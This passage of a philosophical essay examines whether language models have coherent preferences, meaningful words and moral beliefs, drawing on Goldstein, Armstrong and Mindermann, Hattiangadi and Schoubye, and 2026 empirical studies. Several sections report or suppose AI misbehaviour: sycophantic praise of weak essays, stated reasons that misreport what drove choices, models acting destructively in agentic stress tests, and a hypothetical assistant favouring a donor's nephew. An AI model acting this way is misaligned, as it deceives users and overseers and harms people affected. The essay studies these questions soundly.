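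Interpreters also now have more behaviour to study. Herrmann and Levinstein said that language models do no long-term planning and merely output probabilities for words. Friedman and Duede describe systems that search the web, write and run code, and draft and send emails. An interpreter can now compare what such a system says with what it does.

### Can a word predictor have coherent preferences?

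Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models may have minds. According to Friedman and Duede, their case is that several leading theories of representation imply that these models have internal representations. If beliefs and desires are internal representations with the right functions, researchers can look for them directly, since they have perfect access to a model's internals. Interpretivists have a harder task because they rely more on behaviour. But Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether models use their representations of truth as people use beliefs.

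In a paper of his own, Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that predicting words is the wrong kind of process for producing coherent choices. Suppose someone asks a model, in three separate conversations, whether it would rather travel by boat or train, by train or car, and by car or boat. The model gives each possible ranking some probability of being the right one:

| Ranking | Probability |
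|---|---|
| boat, train, car | 0.4 |
| train, car, boat | 0.2 |
| car, boat, train | 0.2 |
| car, train, boat | 0.2 |

It then gives whichever answer is more probable. Boat beats train, train beats car, and car beats boat, each by 0.6 to 0.4. Each ranking is consistent, but the model's choices form a cycle. A committee of ten people can get the same result by voting, even if every member is consistent. Someone could repeatedly charge the model a small fee to exchange its ticket for one it would choose instead. After three exchanges, it would have paid three fees and be holding its original ticket.

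Forecasts cause similar trouble. Ann and Bea are in a race that only one person can win, and a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right:

| Probability that the forecast is right | Ann wins | Bea wins | Ann or Bea wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If it always gives the most probable answer, it will give 30% for Ann and 40% for Bea, but only 30% for "Ann or Bea", because two of the forecasts give that figure. Suppose it buys and sells bets that pay $100 at these prices. It pays $30 for a bet on Ann and $40 for a bet on Bea, and receives $30 for selling a bet on "Ann or Bea", which leaves it down $40. If either woman wins, it collects $100 and pays out $100, and if neither wins, no money changes hands, so it loses $40 either way. A person with the same doubts would average the forecasts and say 21%, 25% and 46%,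 where the third figure is the sum of the first two.

Goldstein thinks the inconsistent preferences of language models matter for interpretivists. People's preferences are sometimes inconsistent too, but we can usually explain what someone does by what she wants, apart from some noise or a few particular biases. He thinks a language model's behaviour is better explained by saying that it produces words to which it assigns high probability. He doesn't think coherent probabilities inside the model would count as beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce its choices.

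This last argument is incomplete. Nerve cell activity explains what people do, but Davidson thought that beliefs and desires can explain it too. Similarly, a language model might calculate which ticket best serves some goal and therefore make the word for that ticket highly probable. Its desires would then have influenced its choice through the probabilities. Goldstein would need to show that nothing like this happens inside language models, and he can't show it just by pointing out that they output probable words.

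His formal results also require the model to be quite uncertain about which answer is right, and its probabilities for different sentences to fit together according to what the sentences mean. A model that first averaged the three forecasts and was then nearly sure that "21%" was the right answer about Ann would avoid this problem. Goldstein expects models to remain uncertain because they learn from varied text. But developers also train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, which might make them much more certain. His examples show only how incoherence could arise, and he recognises that its extent is an open question.

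The evidence Goldstein cites suggests that one kind of incoherence can diminish. A model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to say who the first woman in space was. GPT-4 made this sort of mistake much less often than GPT-3. But this improvement brings a model closer to meeting only one of Goldstein's conditions, so it does not show that the cycles in the model's choices will disappear.

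Goldstein himself points to another solution. If the model answers all three travel questions in one conversation, it can see its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. An interpreter could then attribute preferences to an agent that exists only for that conversation. Another conversation with the same model might produce an agent that prefers cars to boats. The interpreter would have to say which agent she was interpreting, as she would with an actor who plays several parts.

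### A goal and its opposite

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises a difficulty for Chalmers that would remain even if models were coherent. Interpretivism holds that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it, but several incompatible interpretations may be equally good. A thought log would then partly reflect its designer's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify strict constraints on interpretation, such as ideal rationality. Ideal rationality would be an awkward choice if Goldstein is right that language models can't satisfy it.

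Two equally good logs might differ harmlessly, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, but it would be much worse if one recorded that a system wanted to help its users and the other that it wanted to harm them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's choices are always compatible with such a pair of interpretations. They were asking how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies equally to people watching machines.

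They describe an agent by its policy, reward function and planner. The policy, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so she has nothing more to learn by watching the agent.

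Their first theorem is that any reward function at all is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line: let the planner be one that produces this policy whatever the rewards are. Suppose a delivery robot always turns left at a certain fork. At least three interpretations fit:

| Value of turning left | Value of turning right | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the highest value |
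| −1 | 0 | It takes the action with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | It turns left whatever the values are |

The second interpretation reverses the signs in the first and treats the robot as choosing as badly as it can. Any agent can be reinterpreted this way. The opposite planner, −p, responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A chess program that tries to win makes the same moves as one that wants to lose but always chooses the worst move for losing.

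Most people would reject the second, reversed description of the chess program as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the reversed description is hardly more complicated than the first, because switching both signs takes only a short instruction.

Interpretations like the three in the table are also among the simplest possible. We can calculate an agent's policy from any correct account of its goals and planning. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into a description of an agent that values exactly the actions it performs, or of one that has no goals at all. So these interpretations can be only slightly longer than the shortest correct one.

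A realistic account of a human being is probably much longer, because it would have to state the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people are willing to pay, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer but do not prove it. Their measure also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true account of human beings was a single symbol. They therefore restrict their results to languages that can briefly express operations such as switching the signs.

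A mistake about an agent's reward function could have serious consequences. An argument that builds on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues shows that if an observer knows nothing about how an agent plans, then whatever she does on its behalf, her choice will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function she cannot rule out.

### Which assumptions would settle it?

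Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot get these assumptions from observation. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

One common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but make random errors. It fails when errors are systematic. If a man buys cigarettes every day and regrets it every evening, an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that he is happy to smoke. Some researchers instead allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works better if they have chosen the right bias, but an observer with the wrong model can be confidently mistaken.

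The assumptions an observer needs also differ in strength. Lewis's Rationalization Principle is enough to reject the interpretation that a chess program wants to lose, because on that interpretation the program never has a good reason for its moves. The principle requires only that agents generally pursue what they want, which is arguably part of what "want" means, so the program doesn't have to share any of our values. One of the use principles Chalmers describes contains the same idea, that a system desires roughly what it would bring about if its beliefs were true.

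The Rationalization Principle does not rule out the robot that values left turns for their own sake, because that robot is rational, like the woman who simply likes posting envelopes. Williams could dismiss her supposed liking as unreasonable, but an interpreter should be less confident in dismissing the robot's, because an engineer may have trained it to turn left and do nothing else.

She can look inside the robot, though, whereas the observer in the theorem knows only what the agent does. If the robot stores an address, compares routes to it, and changes its route when the stored address is changed, it is probably trying to reach that address. Even then, she has to assume that agents pursue what they want. If the robot picks the route with the lowest number, the number could be a penalty it wants to minimize or a reward it perversely avoids. Only the programmer's name for the number distinguishes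 the two in the code.

Attribution is harder when an agent is competent on either interpretation. Suppose an assistant built on a language model praises nearly every essay that students show it, even weak ones. It may want to please the students, or it may want to judge the essays accurately but be bad at it. Assuming that agents generally pursue what they want does not settle which, since the assistant might be pursuing either aim. A probe might show that the assistant marks "this essay is weak" as true while it writes the praise, which would suggest that it wants to please. But researchers can train and check probes only on settled matters such as capital cities, so they would need some assurance of uniformity before they trusted one about essays. They could also consider how such assistants are trained, which involves adjusting a model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly.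 According to Herrmann and Levinstein, this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is some evidence that the assistant praises weak essays to please.

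## When an AI system uses moral words, does it have moral beliefs or values?

Suppose a student asks the assistant that praised her weak essay whether it would be wrong to hand in one that a friend wrote. It will probably say yes, because doing so would deceive her teacher and be unfair to her classmates. The herders had no word for "ought", so their interpreter had to look for normative beliefs in how they treated one another's goats. A language model uses all our moral words fluently, but its interpreter still has to find out whether those words have the same role in its decisions and criticisms as they have in ours.

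Three claims about the assistant's answer are easy to confuse:

- Its sentence "That would be wrong" is meaningful.
- It has the concept of wrongness.
- It believes that handing in the friend's essay would be wrong, or it values honesty.

An exam hall notice that reads "Cheating is wrong" is meaningful, although it has no concepts. A student may have the concept of wrongness without believing that cheating is wrong. She may also believe that cheating is wrong without caring, just as the killer Robert Harris believed that his crimes were wrong without caring.

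### Do its words mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that the assistant's sentence is even meaningful. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window," but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. So what the word meant must depend on her intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same holds for words whose meaning varies with context, including modal words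 like "must" and "ought". If the assistant tells a student that she ought to name her sources, then on their view nothing determines whether it is talking about morality, university rules or how to get a good mark.

Sita need not think about her intention, as long as her concept of the mammal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. A program first splits text into short strings of characters and gives each string a number, so "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat is meant. The model learns which numbers tend to follow which others. Models with the same design have been trained on protein data and brain scans, and a language model gets no information that its own numbers stand for words.

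*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) describes a later step that weakens this argument. Current language models start with one list of numbers for each word, then replace it with one that depends on the surrounding words. "Bank" gets one list near "river" and a different one near "loan". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still object that any set of numbers has many possible interpretations, but so does any pattern of activity in nerve cells, and nobody concludes from this that Sita has no concepts.

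Other philosophers think that a language model can inherit meaning from the people whose text it learned from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine that Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its words in the same way, since its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss this argument at length.

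Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word also requires an intention. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any intention required must be very slight, such as an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that a model could not have it.

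Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose texts look exactly like English but mean something very different. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as one trained on ours. They use this to argue against likening a language model to a photocopier, whose copies keep the original's meaning because the machine preserves what makes the original intelligible. The example shows that nothing inside a model determines what its words mean. But someone who thinks words inherit their meaning from their history should expect this, and can say that the words of the two identical models differ in meaning, just as "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.

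Grindrod thinks a language model's words can be meaningful without the model having any mental states, because the words depend on a language that already exists. He finds it implausible that models have representations of their own in the way that minds do. On an account he takes from Gareth Evans, a model can use a person's name meaningfully, but it cannot be one of the name's "producers", the people whose dealings with that person keep the name attached to him.

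According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, people only pretend that a model's output has meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. They call this ersatz meaning and allow that we can gain knowledge by relying on it. But the ant's trail looks like a sentence by luck, whereas the assistant's sentence has its form because people have used those words to say things. Grindrod's view explains this difference better. If he is right, "That would be wrong" is about wrongness and may well be true, but this gives us no more reason to attribute a moral belief to the assistant than to the notice in the exam hall.

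### Following norms and taking part in them

A system that has a concept should be able to do more than produce the right word. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A program that captions photographs conforms to a norm of English if it reliably produces "There is a tiger" when the photograph shows a tiger. A person who says the same thing can also treat the norm as a reason. If a friend tells her that the animal is only his large tabby cat, she can look again and take back what she said, or defend it by pointing to the stripes. People can also dispute the norm itself. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for tax purposes, and it ruled that they were vegetables.

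Schlangen argues that greater accuracy would not remove this difference. A program could be so accurate that nobody ever needed to correct it only if its training data contained a single correct set of norms. People disagree about which plants are weeds, so no program can apply the word in a way that satisfies everyone. The problem is even clearer with moral words. A program that learned the word "just" from both the northern and the southern villagers could not agree with both about the old thief, so it would have to take a side or describe the dispute.

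Schlangen, writing about caption programs and GPT-3, an early language model, thought that a system would come closer to using language meaningfully if it kept a coherent set of norms, explained itself by them and responded to correction. Today's chatbots do some of this. But suppose an assistant says cheating is wrong, a student replies "Says who?", and the assistant at once agrees that cheating is fine, then agrees with the next student that it is wicked. It would be responding to correction without holding anyone, including itself, to a norm. Holding people to a norm requires some willingness to disagree with them. The reasons the assistant gives should also have some influence on what it does, and researchers can test whether they do.

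Pock, Ye and Moore are more generous in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*. They propose a theory of meaning that applies to more than humans, and conclude that language models already grasp "in concept" the constructions of human society, in which they include morality, gender and race. If people constructed morality, then knowing how they did so may be enough to grasp it, and a model that has learned from so many moral arguments has plenty of evidence about that. But the outsider who studied the proud tribe grasped "plonk" in this sense. She could explain the word and predict how the tribe would apply it, yet she never used it to decide how to treat a stranger. Hare noticed that people sometimes use "good" in a similar way, as if in inverted commas, to mean what others call good. A model could grasp morality in concept and still use every moral word this way.

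### Learning "right" from examples

Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, has an entry called *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*. It considers whether a powerful AI system that is otherwise good at language would learn what "right" refers to from how people use the word. The entry gives several arguments that we would not like the result if somebody told such a system to do the right thing.

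One argument is that the examples a system learns from may not show everything that matters morally. Suppose 18 things matter to whether an act is right, but only 17 of them vary in the text. If the other one is consent, and the people in every story about helping had agreed to be helped, the system could not learn from these stories that consent matters. It might then think it right to drug the water supply to make everyone content. The entry adds that a system searching for the best possible act will tend to choose extreme cases, where missing a consideration is likely to do the most harm. We also could not define "right" as whatever people would agree to call right, because a powerful system might find ways to persuade them of almost anything.

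A critic replies on the same page that these arguments are weak. If "right" is a complicated category, a system may need more examples to learn it. And a system that tries to do right need not search for the act that scores highest. It might have an incomplete set of views, some tentative and some quite firm, such as that it should not override people's choices about their own lives. That is closer to what we ordinarily mean by "do the right thing", since someone who says this to a plumber does not expect him to look for the best act in the world. People have also written a great deal about consent, so any consideration the system missed would have to be more obscure. The critic's reply is less helpful if nobody has ever mentioned that consideration.

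Theories of content describe the mistake about the water supply differently. On a causal theory like Boyd's, the system's word might refer to whatever has the other 17 features, in which case the system would speak truly when it called drugging the water "right". If the word inherits its meaning from English, the system says something false. Williams would also say that it has a false belief about what is right, provided that the word plays the appropriate role in its thinking. But the Arbital entry is about what the system would do, and it would drug the water whichever theory is correct.

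### The reason given and the reason that counted

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can report what drives their choices. They asked four fairly small models, each in two settings, to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug was low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (roughly, how well patients keep taking it), and neither drug in a pair was better in every way. Other versions concerned public policies and software.

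Freedman and Toni used a model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute, then tested these estimates on 100 new problems. They scored low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. For each attribute, they subtracted the second option's score from the first's and multiplied the difference by the attribute's weight, then added the results. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is high in efficacy and drug B is low, which contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. A is one level worse on safety, which contributes −1, and one level better on adherence, which contributes 0.5. They are equally durable. The total is 2.5, which in the logistic regression that Freedman and Toni used means about a 92% chance of choosing A, if the model has no general leaning towards either option. Efficacy contributes most to this choice, so if the model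 chooses A and names adherence as its reason, it has not named the attribute that most influenced its choice.

The estimates predicted 80.4% of the choices in the new problems, so the models were not choosing at random. But the attribute a model named as most important was the one that drove its predicted choice only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches are unimportant because two attributes counted almost equally. Mismatches occurred in 42.0% of cases when the contributions were closest and in 11.0% when one attribute was clearly ahead. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute as most important in fewer than 1% of cases.

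Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the named attribute was not the driver. Removing the information about the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the information about the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. This suggests that the named attribute often had some influence. That influence may be smaller than it appears, because across the whole study, two versions of the same problem led to different choices about 27% of the time even when the researchers only reordered the information or reran the model.

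None of these attributes was moral, and the problems were highly artificial, but researchers could easily adapt the method to moral choices. Suppose a model's stated reason for choosing between transplant patients was how long they had waited, but its choices depended on their chances of survival. An interpreter would have good reason to doubt the stated reason, though she could still say that the model gave weight to saving lives. Freedman and Toni claim only that models have "superficial belief", a fairly stable pattern of local priorities that the models can only partly report.

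### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared what models say they value with the advice they choose. They asked ten models how well each of the 40 short descriptions in a standard questionnaire fitted them. The answers gave each model a score for each of ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. They then turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options that expressed different values.

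In one example, a separated parent learns that the child's father plans to take their three-year-old to play on a bouncy castle at his new partner's house, although the parents had agreed to talk before introducing a new partner. The parent could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on how much fun the child will have, or appeal to family traditions.

The correlation between the models' stated and enacted values was 0.32, where 1 would mean the two had the same pattern and about 0 would mean they were unrelated. Huang and colleagues also tested 55 people and found a correlation of 0.41 among the 47 who passed enough attention checks to be included. If the gap between stated and enacted values showed that models have no values, it would come close to showing that people have none either.

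The gap may also arise because proposing a meeting is sensible advice for the parent, whatever the adviser values most. The choices of every pair of the ten models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, and the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with the average human choices, although individual people differed widely. We would expect this if some options were better advice than others. In that case, the choices would be weaker evidence of values than Huang and colleagues suppose.

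In a second experiment, models had to pick the option that best expressed a given value, and four of them averaged 88.7% accuracy. When the researchers instead told them to answer as a person who strongly held that value, accuracy fell by up to 6.6%. Huang and colleagues describe this as knowing but being unwilling to act. But pretending to be ambitious is different from being ambitious. An honest person may play a liar badly, and this would hardly show that she has no values of her own.

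A better test would compare how a model judges an act with whether it performs that act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test in which a model first judges an act as an observer, then faces the same situation as an agent whose actions the researchers record. A model may call the act wrong and then perform it. The paper's title attributes the difference between models that act on their judgement and models that do not to post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust how a model responds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between judgement and action widens sharply when models act autonomously. In hypothetical companies and other stress tests, models that do well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively when they face conflicting goals or social pressure.

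These results resemble weakness of will much more closely than the questionnaire results do. Even so, an interpreter should check whether the model treats the second situation as real or is only going along with a story, as the lawyer goes along with the claim that her client is innocent.

### Right answers for the right reasons

A model may give good moral answers without responding to anything that makes them good. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* reports that in February 2026 the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a proposal in *Nature* for testing whether models do this. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A pupil who copies the correct answers from her neighbour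 performs well in an exam but isn't competent in the subject.

Haas and colleagues suggest two kinds of test. One uses cases that seldom appear in training text, such as a man donating sperm so that his infertile son and the son's partner can have a child. This superficially resembles incest but lacks most of what makes incest wrong. A model that condemned it might just be reacting to words that usually accompany condemnation. The other kind changes one detail at a time. For example, it is usually wrong to lie to your wife, so a competent model should change its verdict if the lie keeps her surprise party secret, but not if the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

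The format of a question can also change a model's answer. UAB Reporter (2026) quotes the *Nature* paper on a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to pick from a list or write a short reply. This is a problem for Huang and colleagues. They found little change in the models' choices across five different wordings, but all their scenarios were multiple-choice.

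Researchers don't agree about what moral competence is. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By Schlangen's standard, a system could do that by merely conforming. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a stronger sense that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and judges that current models are not competent in that sense. Joshua May, who wrote the *Nature* paper with Haas, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

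A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes such a model as lacking stable underlying commitments. No set of tests can rule this out completely. But if a model kept responding to morally relevant details and ignoring irrelevant ones in cases unlike any in its training text, a sceptic would need to say what else moral understanding involves. One plausible answer is that moral considerations should also affect what the model does, which a test of its verdicts does not measure.

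### The same assistant under three theories of content

What these results show about concepts and beliefs depends on what gives a thought its content. One theory explains content by a concept's normative role, another by what Davidson's interpreter would attribute, and Williams's by the reasons there are. The table is based on the assumption that the attributes in Freedman and Toni's experiment were moral ones.

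| Result | Normative role | Davidson | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute a model names is often not the one that drove its choice | The model treats the driver as a reason, whatever it says | It is sometimes wrong about its own reasons, which charity allows if its choices are mostly coherent | What it names matters less than whether the driver was a good reason |
| A model's questionnaire answers fit its choices poorly | Its choices are the better guide to its values | An interpreter should look for attitudes that make sense of both, as she does with people | Choosing good advice is reasonable whatever it values most, so this shows little |
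| A model passes tests of moral competence | It may lack the concept of wrongness if its verdicts never guide what it does | It picks out the same features as we do, which is good evidence that it shares our concept | It responds to moral reasons, which is good evidence that "wrong" refers to wrongness |

The theories differ most over a system that makes good moral judgments but acts against them. Suppose an assistant runs a hospital's waiting list. When asked whether it would be wrong to move a rich donor's nephew to the top, it says yes and gives good reasons, and it passes every test of competence. But when the director hints that the donor would be grateful, it moves the nephew up, and it regularly does this sort of thing. If anyone describes the decision to it afterwards, it says the decision was wrong.

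On a theory based on normative role, the assistant is like the weavers, who used "vask" to blame people but never to decide what to do. Wedgwood connects wrongness with preferences about what to do, so on his view the assistant probably lacks the concept. Skorupski connects wrongness with blame, so on his view the answer depends on whether the assistant blames anyone. It writes criticism, but that may not be enough if blame involves anger.

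If the assistant has only ever dealt with text, Davidson might deny that it has beliefs about anything, including waiting lists. If it can triangulate with the nurses on patients and events, he could attribute moral beliefs to it more readily than a theorist who requires moral judgements to guide action. People act against their better judgement, so he could say that the assistant believes the move is wrong and makes it anyway, as long as the rest of its attitudes are fairly coherent. The more often the assistant does this, the weaker that interpretation becomes.

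Williams's theory favours the interpretation that makes an agent most reasonable overall. Suppose an AI assistant regularly does what it calls "wrong". On one interpretation, "wrong" refers to wrongness, and the assistant judges reasonably but acts unreasonably. On another, it uses "wrong" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense, to mean what people call wrong. Its judgements are then reasonable conclusions from what people have written, and it can ignore them when acting without being unreasonable, just as an anthropologist can ignore a taboo she has recorded. This second interpretation makes the assistant more reasonable overall, so the theory favours it. The assistant would then have many true beliefs about human opinion and perhaps no moral beliefs.

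This conclusion partly depends on what the assistant's evidence is. Williams takes an agent's experiences as given, but it isn't obvious whether a language model's evidence is about patients or about words. The competence tests might also support the first interpretation. If the assistant rejected a common opinion for a good reason that hardly anyone had noticed, it would be harder to argue that the assistant was only reporting what people call wrong, though it could still be predicting what they would say after more thought.

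Researchers could look for the internal state that marks an act as wrong and change it, as Marks and Tegmark did with truth. If the assistant then moved the nephew up more readily, its judgement must have been restraining it to some extent, and the comparison with the weavers would no longer fit. But the assistant might have learned in training to avoid whatever people disapprove of, and an interpreter would then have the same difficulty as with the herder who waits his turn after a beating.
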